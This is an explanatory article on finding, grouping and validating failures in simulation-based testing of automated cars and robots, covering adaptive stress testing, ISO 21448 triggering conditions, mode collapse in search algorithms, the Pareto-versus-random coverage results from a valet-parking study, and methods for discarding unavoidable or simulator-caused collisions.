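# Finding, grouping and fixing distinct failures in simulation-based testing

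## Simulated failure search and what a triggering condition is

Simulation-based testing means running a machine, or the software that controls it, in a computer model of its surroundings to see how it behaves. Engineers use it for automated cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and robots, because many dangerous situations are rare in the real world or too costly to stage there. A person can write the test situations, or a search algorithm can choose them, steering towards those in which the system does badly. Such a search can return hundreds of failing tests, many of them nearly identical. Whoever repairs the system needs a list of the different problems, the conditions under which each one arises, and a way to check that a repair has worked.

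### The search loop

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the parts these searches share. The system under test is the component whose failures the tester seeks. It may be a pedestrian detector, a control policy, or a whole driving stack, which is the software that turns sensor data into steering and braking. The simulator connects this system to an environment of roads, weather and other road users. The tester acts on the environment through test parameters, such as a pedestrian's starting distance, or through disturbances, which are inputs that change from one time step to the next, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's swerves.

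Searching for failures in simulation also needs a requirement, which specifies what must not happen, and a numerical score, which measures how close a run came to violating it. In each round, the search algorithm proposes parameters or disturbances, the simulator runs them, the scoring function computes the score from the recorded run, and the algorithm uses the score to choose its next proposal. In the survey's notation, the simulator is a function f that maps a disturbance sequence x to a trajectory of states s = f(x), and the requirement ψ is a property that s either satisfies or does not.

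Most of these methods treat f as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading its outputs without reasoning about its internals. Engineers can prove properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this approach.

A tester can write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. One of the survey's examples is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Such a formula gives each run a score called robustness, which is large when the run stays far from a violation, close to zero when it nearly violates the requirement, and negative when it does. For collisions, a simpler score is enough, the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between two road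 users during the run. The choice of score matters because the algorithm has no other information about danger. Robustness, for instance, can change abruptly, and a variable with large numerical values can dominate it.

### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

Falsification is the search for a counterexample, which is any x whose trajectory f(x) breaks ψ. Random sampling would eventually find one, but mature systems fail so rarely that this can take impractically long. An optimiser can use the score to find one sooner. The survey separates falsification from two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the overall probability of failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes the same three tasks for ships. It also repeats the standard caveat that falsification can produce evidence of unsafe behaviour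 but cannot prove correctness.

A counterexample can also be useless if no driving system could avoid the failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. An optimiser with free control of the other car will find this unavoidable collision, so Lee and colleagues looked for how the system is most likely to fail rather than whether it can fail.

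Adaptive stress testing (AST) needs a probability model of the disturbances, which engineers build from data or expert knowledge. Write xₜ for the disturbance at time t, sₜ for the state of the simulation, and E for the set of failure states. AST then solves the following problem:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E

The product is the likelihood of the whole disturbance sequence, and the constraint allows only sequences that end in failure. If one failing sequence has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and another has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the products are 0.1 and about 0.008. AST therefore ranks the first sequence, with its three mildly unusual steps, above the second, which depends on one very unlikely step.

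Lee and colleagues solve the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. The program acts as the adversary, choosing the disturbances. At every step before the end, it receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ). Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, maximizing the sum of these rewards amounts to finding the most likely sequence. If the run ends in failure, the program receives a fixed bonus, regardless of how severe the failure is. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, so safe runs that came closer to failure are penalized less. If the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the program puts finding a failure first and maximizing likelihood second. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to find likely near mid-air collisions.

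In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) applied AST to a car approaching a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses. Their learner needs only three operations from the simulator: reset it to a starting state, advance it by one step, and check whether the run has ended. They trained one learner over a continuous range of starting conditions, with the car starting between about 26 and 44 metres away, because different starting points can lead to different failures.

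A perception component fails when its output misrepresents the world, whereas failure in the crosswalk study is an event in the simulated world. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) searched for sequences of simulated rain that corrupt the output of LiDAR, a laser range sensor. They counted a failure when the system lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or predicted a future position more than 15 metres off. Over 123 driving scenes recorded in clear weather, with simulated rain of 20 to 40 millimetres an hour added, AST had a failure rate of 51.2%, compared with 25.1% for the random-sampling baseline.

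Falsification and AST each optimise a single quantity, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that they tend to converge on a single failure. We call this tendency mode collapse.

### Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies

Even a varied set of counterexamples only shows individual runs, not what caused the failures. For road vehicles, the terms for describing those causes come from ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, but the system, working as its developers built it, is inadequate for the situation. Machine-learned perception is a typical source of such hazards.

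ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to an inability to cope with foreseeable misuse. The weakness that the condition activates is called a functional insufficiency. It can be an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap in what the developers asked for, such as omitting an uncommon road sign. It can also be a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor.

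The standard links these terms in a causal chain. A triggering condition activates an insufficiency in an element of the system, which then produces a deficient output, and that output, alone or together with others, leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. ISO's own example is an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. Identifying that circumstance takes more than noting that a sign was present, because the system presumably passes most signs without braking.

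Several triggering conditions can activate the same insufficiency, and some insufficiencies cause harm only when combined with others elsewhere in the system. ISO uses the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition that has not yet been shown to be able to start the reaction, and most conditions that a failure search suggests begin with that status. The 2022 definitions remain in force, but ISO is preparing a second edition of the standard, which entered the working-draft stage in July 2026 according to *ISO/WD 21448*, a listing by the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

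A safety analysis needs triggering conditions because a failing run covers only one case. Moving the pedestrian by a metre creates a different run, which may or may not fail. A condition covers a range of runs, so engineers can estimate how often it occurs on the road and therefore how much risk it carries. They can also use it to design countermeasures. Those in the standard include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing control back to the driver, and a restriction has to specify when it applies.

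Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe the same step using the standard's division of scenarios into known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous. Search and analysis move scenarios from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous, and a countermeasure can then make them safe. In their tests of a simulated robot, they clustered the results after the search and identified triggering conditions from the clusters, as evidence for a safety case.

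Evidence gathered under one condition may also fail to hold under another. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) set a LiDAR car detector to discard its uncertain detections so that the share of wrong ones stayed below a limit. When they counted each frame as an independent observation, some settings chosen at near distance broke the limit at far distance, and some chosen in clear weather broke it in rain. But frames from one recording resemble each other, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show whether the settings broke the limit. With either method, passing in clear weather did not establish that the detector would pass in rain.

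### Three senses of "the same failure"

Identifying triggering conditions from individual runs requires grouping the runs that show the same failure, and "the same failure" can mean three things. Two failures may have similar inputs, with test parameters or disturbances that are close together. They may show similar behaviour, for example when the detector misses the pedestrian in both. Or they may have the same cause, a single weakness in the system whose repair would remove both. A search records inputs and behaviour but not the cause, which the repair depends on.

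In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a set of collisions in which behaviour and cause do not always correspond. They ran two existing search tools, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, for six hours each against the same driving stack, starting from the same four scenarios. For each collision, they checked which modules of the stack had made errors: perception, prediction of other vehicles' movements, planning, or control.

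| Module in error before the collision | AVFuzzer | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction only | 17 | 57 |
| Planning only | 23 | 9 |
| Control only | 2 | 3 |
| No single module | 47 | 190 |

Every entry in the table is a collision, so sorting by outcome would put them all in one group. But the errors behind them were in at least four places, and the mix depended on the search tool. The table is only a rough guide to cause. The last row holds almost half of AVFuzzer's collisions and more than two thirds of BehAVExplor's. In these, several modules had typically erred, and the method could not attribute the collision to any of them. A module that errs before a collision also may not have caused it. Wang and colleagues injected moderate errors into one module at a time during safe runs, and only 6% of runs failed with errors in perception, 17% with errors in prediction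 and 15% with errors in planning.

Ordinary software shows the opposite mismatch, where one bug can cause thousands of failures that look different. Fuzz testing runs a program on many altered inputs to make it crash, and fuzzing tools then try to discard duplicate crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that nine patches fixed all 57,142 crashes that one tool had counted as unique because their inputs exercised different parts of the code. Fingerprints based on the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash were more accurate, but they still split a single bug into about 46 groups on average. They also merged different bugs, since about 16% of the fingerprints from one bug also appeared in crashes from another. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both errors in current fuzzers for firmware, the software built into devices.

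The patches in that experiment revealed the true number of bugs, but such a check is seldom available for driving systems. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), most modules run in every scenario, so a record of the executed code covers much of the system and does not locate the fault. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) generate variations of a known driving failure, and they had to review the runs by hand to judge whether the original mechanism was still present. In one case, the car originally collided with another road user on its route. A language model given only the failure label produced a variant in which the car ran a red light, but when given a description of the mechanism, it produced one that preserved the collision. They add that near the edge of a failure, the mechanism can persist while its visible symptom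 fades, so two runs can share a cause even though only one counts as a failing test.

### An invented example: the pedestrian detector

In this invented example, the requirement is that a camera-based detector reports a pedestrian standing ahead of the car. The tester varies the sun's elevation from 0 to 90 degrees, the distance to the pedestrian from 10 to 60 metres, and the rain intensity from 0 (dry) to 1 (the heaviest rain simulated). A suitable score is the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present minus the confidence threshold for reporting one, so a negative score means a miss.

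The detector fails under two conditions, which the tester does not know in advance:

- **Glare:** the sun is below 10 degrees. This accounts for 0.8% of driving situations in operation.
- **Distant rain:** rain is above 0.7 and the pedestrian is more than 40 metres away. This accounts for 0.2%.

The example assumes that the detector fails in glare because it performs poorly on overexposed images, and in distant rain because it performs poorly on small, blurred figures. The two ranges overlap when the sun is low, the rain is heavy and the distance is long. The example gives this combination zero probability in operation and treats glare and distant rain as separate failure regions, with a total failure probability of 1.0%.

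A search returns five failures. Elevation is in degrees and distance is in metres, so the table also gives each parameter on a scale from 0 to 1, using elevation / 90 and (distance − 10) / 50. Rain intensity is already on that scale.

| Failure | Sun elevation (degrees) | Distance (m) | Rain | Scaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4 | 22 | 0.1 | (0.04, 0.24, 0.10) |
| F2 | 5 | 24 | 0.1 | (0.06, 0.28, 0.10) |
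| F3 | 4 | 23 | 0.2 | (0.04, 0.26, 0.20) |
| F4 | 6 | 21 | 0.0 | (0.07, 0.22, 0.00) |
| F5 | 50 | 48 | 0.8 | (0.56, 0.76, 0.80) |

All five failures show the same behaviour, a missed pedestrian, but they have two causes, with glare behind F1 to F4 and distant rain behind F5. Grouping them by their inputs gives the same division only because the search happened to find four points close together and one far away. A sixth failure at 8 degrees, 58 metres and rain of 0.6 would also be a glare failure, since the rain is too light for the other region. However, its straight-line distance in scaled values is 0.55 from F5 and 0.88 from F1, so a tester who grouped failures only by how close their inputs are would put it with the rain failure.

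## Why a search returns the same failure many times

Four of the five failures in the invented pedestrian example came from glare, and the results of a real search can be far more lopsided. Sometimes a search repeats a failure because of how the algorithm moves through the test parameters, and restarting it from other points can help. Restarts do little when the repetition comes from the quantity being optimised, because every new run then moves toward the same failure.

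### How a search settles on one failure

An optimiser that lowers a score step by step ends at a low point that depends on where it began. The basin of a low point is the set of starting points that lead to it. Suppose that the pedestrian detector's score begins to fall once the sun drops below 45 degrees, but responds to rain and distance only when rain exceeds 0.6 and the pedestrian is more than 35 metres away. Half of all starting points then lie on the slope towards glare and a fifth on the slope towards distant rain. A tenth lie on both, and from these the optimiser follows the steeper slope. Leaving those out, glare has 40% of the starting points and distant rain has 10%, so repeated runs would find glare about four times as often, even though the two failure regions fill nearly equal shares of the parameter space (11% and 12%).

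Genetic algorithms start from many points, which delays convergence on one kind of failure but does not prevent it. They keep a population of tests, discard those with the worst scores, and make new ones by recombining and altering the survivors. If glare failures reach scores of −0.6 and rain failures only −0.2, the algorithm discards the rain failures once it has enough glare failures to fill the population. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this outcome for driving systems, where genetic algorithms often converge too early and the violations they find concentrate in a few clusters. One map in the study has 372 places where a vehicle can start, so five surrounding vehicles allow about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ arrangements, and the failures lie in separate regions of that space.

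Even a perfect solver finds only one best answer to a maximum-likelihood objective, such as the one Lee and colleagues set for adaptive stress testing. Suppose the two failing sequences compared earlier are different failures, A with a likelihood of 0.1 and B with a likelihood of 0.0081. Lowering one of A's step probabilities from 0.4 to 0.39 gives a variant with a likelihood of 0.0975, still far above B's. A list of the hundred most likely failures could therefore contain only versions of A.

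Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) names two suitable solvers: Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of disturbances, and trust region policy optimisation, which trains a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible disturbances at each step. Training begins with a policy that spreads probability across many disturbances. After each batch of runs, the algorithm raises the probability of the disturbances that earned above-average reward, so the next batch contains more of them.

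Suppose four runs in the first batch end in failure A and one in failure B. Both earn the same bonus for failing, so their rewards differ only in log-likelihood. In an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each sequence by the exponential of its reward, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 0.1 / 0.0081, or about 12, with each update. It goes from 4:1 to 49:1 and then to 610:1. By then a batch of a hundred runs will most likely contain no B, and an algorithm that learns only from its own runs learns nothing more about B. Practical algorithms take smaller steps, which slows the process but doesn't reverse it. Varying the starting positions, as Koren and Kochenderfer did at their crosswalk, spreads the failures out somewhat, but one failure still scores highest from each start.

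Mutating known failures repeats them more directly. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) collects evidence from ordinary software that failing inputs tend to form contiguous regions, more often compact blocks or strips than scattered points. Trouble spots are therefore good places to search. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a tool that looks for near misses in runs without a failure and slightly changes the simulation state at those points, which often produces a failure quickly. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reviews other driving-test tools that search near high-risk cases or refine around failures they already have.

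Small changes to a near miss can produce a failure that the tester has not seen, but small changes to a known failure mostly reproduce it. In the pedestrian example, failure F1 has the sun at 4 degrees, the pedestrian at 22 metres and rain of 0.1. If a search changes the sun by up to 5 degrees, the distance by up to 5 metres and the rain by up to 0.1, every resulting test has the sun at 9 degrees or lower and so fails because of glare. None of these tests comes near the distant-rain region. The search would have a failure rate of 100% and find nothing new.

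### The argument against Pareto optimisation

Testers often use more than one score for each test, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian and how fast it was moving at the time. Pareto optimisation handles several scores without adding them up. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The tests that no other test dominates form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, fills each new population with undominated tests first. If there are too many to fit, it keeps those with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how isolated a test's scores are from the others.

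Because the front contains many tests with different trade-offs, this method might seem to protect against repetition. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that it does not. They make two assumptions:

- The search optimises several numerical scores at once by Pareto optimality.
- The failure region has as many dimensions as there are scores. With two scores, for instance, the failing combinations fill an area and not just a line.

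With m scores, the Pareto front has at most m − 1 dimensions. If a car fails whenever it is both too close and too fast, the failing combinations of closeness and speed fill a two-dimensional area. The front is the part of that area's edge where the car can get closer only by going slower. This edge is at most a curve, which cannot fill an area, so most of the failure region lies off the front. Sorokin and colleagues extend this reasoning to the test parameters. With n parameters, the failing tests fill an n-dimensional region, but the Pareto set has at most n − 1 dimensions.

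The extension to parameters holds only if the scores vary throughout the failure region. If every glare test had the same scores, none would dominate another, and the undominated tests could fill the whole region. Sorokin and colleagues assume that no parameter or score is redundant, but this still allows the scores to be constant across part of the parameter space.

A more serious difficulty is that dimension does not determine how well a finite number of tests covers a region. Any finite set of points has dimension zero, including the tests of a random search, so coverage depends on how the points are spaced. NSGA-II also runs many tests before it reaches the front, and some of those tests fail. The argument is therefore a prediction of where the search ends up, and an experiment is needed to measure how much of the failure region the search covers on the way.

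NSGA-II's crowding distance does little to spread those tests out, because it compares their scores and not their parameters. A glare failure and a distant-rain failure with the same scores would count as crowded together, and the algorithm could drop either one.

The objection also depends on the tester's goal, because sometimes the tester wants the Pareto front itself. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) applies combinations of four kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the inputs of image, language and code models. It searches for the best trade-offs between harming performance and keeping the input recognisable, which form a Pareto front by definition. The study tested all 1,296 combinations to establish the true front, and NSGA-II recovered it up to 2.15 times as fast as the other search methods.

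### The valet-parking experiment

Sorokin and colleagues tested their claim on an industrial system that parks a car without a driver. In the simulated scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and crosses the car's path. The search varied the car's speed (0.3 to 3 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 metres per second) and when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 5 seconds). It used two scores. One combined the lengthwise and sideways distances between the car and the pedestrian, and the other was the car's speed when they were closest.

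To locate the failures, the study simulated all 15,625 combinations of 25 values for each of three parameters, then counted failures under three definitions. Under the large definition, the most lenient, 558 combinations (3.6%) were failures. The medium definition required a closer and faster approach, which reduced the count to 90 (0.6%). The small definition required an even closer approach, which reduced it to 62 (0.4%).

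They then gave each search method 2,000 simulations and repeated every search ten times. In one run under the large definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89. NSGA-II's failures were close together in the parameter space, whereas those of random search were scattered across most of the region that the grid had revealed.

To put a number on this difference, Sorokin and colleagues defined the Coverage Inverted Distance (CID). Let Z be the set of failing grid points and A the set of failures that a search found. For each point z in Z, take the distance d(z, A) to the nearest failure in A, and then average these distances:

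CID(A, Z) = (1 / |Z|) × Σ d(z, A), summed over all z in Z

A low CID means that every part of the failure region has a discovered failure nearby. In an invented example, one parameter ranges from 0 to 1, and the failing grid points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. One search finds failures at 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. The distances from the grid points to the nearest of these are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.6, so the CID is 1.1 / 5 = 0.22. Another search finds only two failures, at 0.2 and 0.9, but covers the region much better. Its distances are 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so its CID is 0.3 / 5 = 0.06.

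Adding a failure to A can lower the CID but can't raise it. Sorokin and colleagues also put the failures from every generation into A, not only those in the final population. Both of these favoured NSGA-II, because it found far more failures than random search.

They also tested a more exploratory version, NSGA-II-D. It also scores each new test on its distance from an archive of earlier ones, and in each generation it replaces the most dominated tests with random ones. A fourth method, OMOPSO, is a Pareto optimiser that moves a swarm of candidate tests through the parameter space. The table gives the average CID over ten runs, measured against the 15,625-point grid.

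| Failure definition | Failing grid points | NSGA-II | NSGA-II-D | OMOPSO | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 558 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| Medium | 90 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 | 0.171 |
| Small | 62 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 | 0.272 |

Random search had the lowest average CID under every definition. Under the large definition, its CID was less than a third of NSGA-II's, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0019). NSGA-II-D closed about half of the gap between NSGA-II and random search under the large definition and three quarters under the small one.

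The other test system was a classifier of handwritten digits. The search altered the shape of a digit 5 until the classifier misread it. Each search ran 1,000 tests, and 20 different starting digits were used. Random search covered the failures significantly better than all three Pareto methods under each of three failure definitions. Across both systems, NSGA-II-D closed 52.1% of the gap on average.

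NSGA-II found a first failure faster than random search. Under the small definition in the parking case, it did so in iteration 3.4 on average, compared with iteration 10 for random search. NSGA-II is therefore the better choice for a tester who needs one counterexample, and the argument for random search applies only when the goal is to map the failure region.

### How far the result carries

Both systems had few parameters, which made the reference grid practical to simulate. With six parameters, a grid of 25 values each would need about 244 million simulations. The failures were also common enough for random search to find. At a failure rate of 3.6%, 2,000 random tests should produce about 72 failures, and at 0.4%, about 8. If failures filled one part in 100,000 of the parameter space, 2,000 random tests would find none 98% of the time. In one trucking application, plain random simulation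 found no failures.

In the parking case, random search's advantage over NSGA-II was already weaker under the small definition, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Ten runs are too few to show whether random search is better or the two methods are equally good when failures are that rare.

The metric suits random search because its reference points lie on a uniform grid, and uniform random sampling spreads failures evenly over the same region. An even spread is a reasonable goal for finding the boundaries of a failure region, but less clearly so for listing causes, because a large region can have fewer causes than a small one. Sorokin and colleagues did not study root causes, so their result concerns only the coverage of failing inputs.

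Earlier comparisons disagree about whether genetic algorithms or random search produce more diverse results. Ebadi and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm produced more diverse failures than random search, while Humeniuk and colleagues found that random search produced more diverse tests than the genetic algorithm NSGA-II. The two studies measured diversity differently. Ebadi and colleagues used the average distance between failures, which can be high even when all failures sit in two tight clumps far apart. CID would penalise those clumps if other parts of the failure region were empty.

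Outside researchers cannot rerun the parking experiment exactly because the software is proprietary, but later studies are relevant to its conclusion. The closest is *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, by the same lead author. In it, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots for unsafe answers and in-car assistants for errors, in 18 configurations. Like NSGA-II-D, their search method adds an archive distance and replaces weak tests. To compare methods fairly, they pooled all failures, clustered them by the meaning of their text, drew samples of equal size from each method, and counted the clusters that each sample reached.

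Guided search without the additions reached 72% of the clusters on average, while random search and the best diversified version both reached 78%. As in the parking result, unaided guided search covered less than random search, but here diversification eliminated the difference. Diversified search also usually found more failures than random search. On one navigation assistant, its two versions found about 128 and 116 failures, compared with 56 for random search. The 78% figures come from equally large samples of failures, so they describe the spread per failure, and the full set from the diversified search may well have reached more clusters.

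In an independent study, *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared random search with a genetic algorithm on a surgical robot controller that withdraws a needle from an eye. They ran 18,412 tests with each method, varying two angles and the depth of the needle. They sorted the failures into seven patterns according to the regions the needle tip passed through before its first violation.

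| | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 624 | 16,477 |
| Grid cells visited per run | 52% | 12% |
| Failure patterns found | 6 | 7 |
| Share of the commonest pattern | 98% | 97% |

The genetic algorithm stayed in a small part of the parameter space, as expected from the account of basins. But its failures were no more concentrated in one pattern than those of random search, and it found so many that they included a rare pattern random search missed. The algorithm was helped by starting with information about risky areas from earlier tests, and the experiment did not compare Pareto methods. Still, the result shows that repetitive inputs need not mean fewer kinds of behaviour. Even a systematic search of every grid cell found only three patterns, because tests within the same cell could fail in different ways.

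Researchers have continued to use Pareto search since the valet-parking study, including that study's lead author. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) adds random replacements to each generation to diversify it. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses NSGA-II in three driving scenarios, one with a crossing pedestrian and three parameters, and discards tests whose parameters repeat those of an earlier one. All the methods compared in *SimFusion* use the same test generator, so the experiment does not show whether random search would have covered more failures.

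### Signs of collapse

A reference grid is rarely practical, but a tester can look for mode collapse in the search's own results. A simple measure is the share of near-duplicates, meaning failures that lie within a chosen distance of one already kept. In the pedestrian example with scaled parameters and a threshold of 0.15, F2, F3 and F4 are near-duplicates of F1, so the share is three out of five, or 60%. At a threshold of 0.10, only F2 is a near-duplicate, and the share drops to 20%. Because the result depends so heavily on the threshold, the tester should set it using examples judged by hand. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a driving-test tool whose threshold was calibrated on about 100 scenarios, some similar and some distinct.

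A system with one small failure region will produce near-duplicates under any search, so a high share of them does not prove that the search has collapsed. Random tests provide a baseline if they find enough failures to compare. If near-duplicates make up a much larger share of the guided search's failures than of an equal number of failures from random tests, the search is probably responsible.

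Repeating the search with different random seeds gives further evidence of whether it has collapsed. If every seed returns its own tight group of failures in a different place, each run has collapsed and the tester should pool the runs. If every seed returns the same group, there may be only one failure region, or every run may be falling into the same basin. The valet-parking results varied more between runs for NSGA-II than for random search. Under the large definition, the standard deviation of the CID across ten runs was 0.055 for NSGA-II and 0.004 for random search.

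The tester can also count how many new clusters appear in each additional hundred runs. The grouping rule has to stay fixed, because regrouping the failures after each batch can itself change the count. Suppose four successive batches add four, one, zero and zero clusters. The search has either found all the distinct failures or become stuck, and the tester can't tell which from the count alone. If a restart from distant points or a random batch then finds a new cluster, the search was stuck.

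Normalised entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread over the clusters, which a count of clusters ignores. It is 1 when the spread is even and 0 when all the failures are in one cluster. For two clusters with shares p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The pedestrian search, with four glare failures and one rain failure, scores 0.72. A search with 99 glare failures and one rain failure has the same two clusters but scores only 0.08.

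## Discarding invalid failures and deciding which of the rest are the same

A count of clusters is informative only if the failures in them are faults of the system under test. A raw set of failures also includes tests that could not happen on a road, collisions that no driving system could have avoided, and simulator errors. The search can find each of these repeatedly, so they can form clusters as tight as those of real failure modes.

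The checks that need the least computation should come first. A program can detect an implausible test from its parameters, and many unavoidable collisions from the recording of the run. Detecting a simulator error usually takes further simulations.

### Implausible tests and unavoidable collisions

*SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) describes a genetic algorithm, scenoRITA, that tests the planning software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack. The algorithm recombines the attributes of two road users, and in one example this gives a pedestrian a speed of 50 km/h. If a car hit fifty such pedestrians, the collisions would share an outcome, a speed range and even a cause, since the car had no time to react, but none would be worth fixing.

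Huai and colleagues therefore limit pedestrians to between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h and set similar limits on the size and speed of other road users. The program replaces any value outside its limits with a random one inside them. Limits on single parameters still allow odd combinations, such as a pedestrian with the average height of a child (0.97 metres) and shoulders 0.67 metres wide.

Unavoidable collisions can be just as uniform. Huai and colleagues ran a modified version of the search tool AVFuzzer for 12 hours and obtained 190 collisions. In 69 of them another vehicle hit the Apollo-driven car from behind, and in the other 121 another vehicle changed lanes recklessly. Sorting them by type would give two clean clusters, neither of which would correspond to a fault in Apollo.

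Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected figures from several studies on how often the tested car was not to blame:

| How the tests were generated | Collisions | Not attributed to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AVFuzzer | 192 | 78.6% |
| DriveFuzz, another search tool | 31 | 32.3% |
| Random starts in the CARLA driving simulator | 104 | 24.0% |

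The share of collisions that are invalid varies too much between methods for a tester to assume a standard correction. Some searches account for responsibility in their reward, which leaves fewer invalid collisions to remove.

scenoRITA uses a simple rule: it ignores a collision if another vehicle hit the car from behind or was on a lane boundary at the time. The rule is cheap, but it can discard real failures. If a car brakes for a misread road sign, as in ISO's example, and the driver behind runs into it, the rule removes the collision, although the braking system caused it.

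Whether the car was at fault is also a separate question from whether it could have avoided the collision. Li and colleagues argue that a test is fair only if the car can handle it within its normal capabilities, such as its maximum braking. To avoid a collision, a car closing at a speed Δv on a vehicle d metres ahead in the same lane must brake at Δv² / (2d) or more, assuming that it brakes at once and the other vehicle holds its speed.

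In one collision that scenoRITA found, Apollo was driving at 8.33 m/s, 7.07 metres behind a vehicle moving at 3.3 m/s. Slowing to that vehicle's speed within the gap requires braking at 5.03² / 14.14, or about 1.8 m/s². Huai and colleagues give 4.92 m/s², which is the braking needed to stop completely within the gap. They count only braking above 4 m/s² as hard, so Apollo could easily have slowed to the other vehicle's speed. It had wrongly predicted that the slow vehicle would leave the road, so this failure belongs in the set.

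Collisions with several moving vehicles have no such formula. A tester can use a reference controller to search for a safe manoeuvre, but if it finds none, a better controller might still have succeeded. Li and colleagues note that computing a safe response can be as complex as designing the driving system itself.

### Failures caused by the simulator

Huai and colleagues also re-ran AutoFuzz, a search tool that had reported many unique violations. With one simulator setting, detected obstacles flickered in and out of view. With another, the simulator left pedestrians out of the data it sent to Apollo, so Apollo drove into them. A tester would see a cluster of runs in which the car failed to stop for pedestrians, and might start changing the planning software even though it had never received the pedestrians' positions.

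In their study of simulator ensembles, Sorokin and colleagues describe a cluster that looks even more like a triggering condition. In the BeamNG simulator, a car steered by a lane-keeping network sometimes moved into the left lane on road segments shorter than 15 metres that led into a left turn. In another simulator, Donkey, the car stayed in its lane on the same kind of road. The condition is specific and plausibly difficult, but the failures may be due more to BeamNG than to the network.

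The study tested three lane-keeping networks on generated roads in BeamNG, Donkey and a third simulator, Udacity. A test failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane. The ensemble method runs each road in two simulators during the search and keeps only the failures that occur in both. The study then checked the failures as follows:

1. Sort the failing roads into a grid by their sharpest curvature and number of turns.
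2. Pick three failures at random from each cell that contains any.
3. Run each one five times in every simulator that the search did not use.
4. Accept it as "simulator-agnostic" only if it fails every time.

The repeated runs are necessary because even a single simulator can give different results for the same test. On average, 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches survived, compared with 65% for a method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the tests, and 70% for the ensemble.

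These percentages overstate the ensemble's advantage, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from a single-simulator search had to recur in two more. The 47% is the most relevant figure for someone searching with one simulator. It means that more than half of the checked failures did not recur reliably in the other simulators. The results also varied widely between networks. With BeamNG and Donkey as the ensemble, almost all failures of two networks recurred, but only about a quarter of the third network's did.

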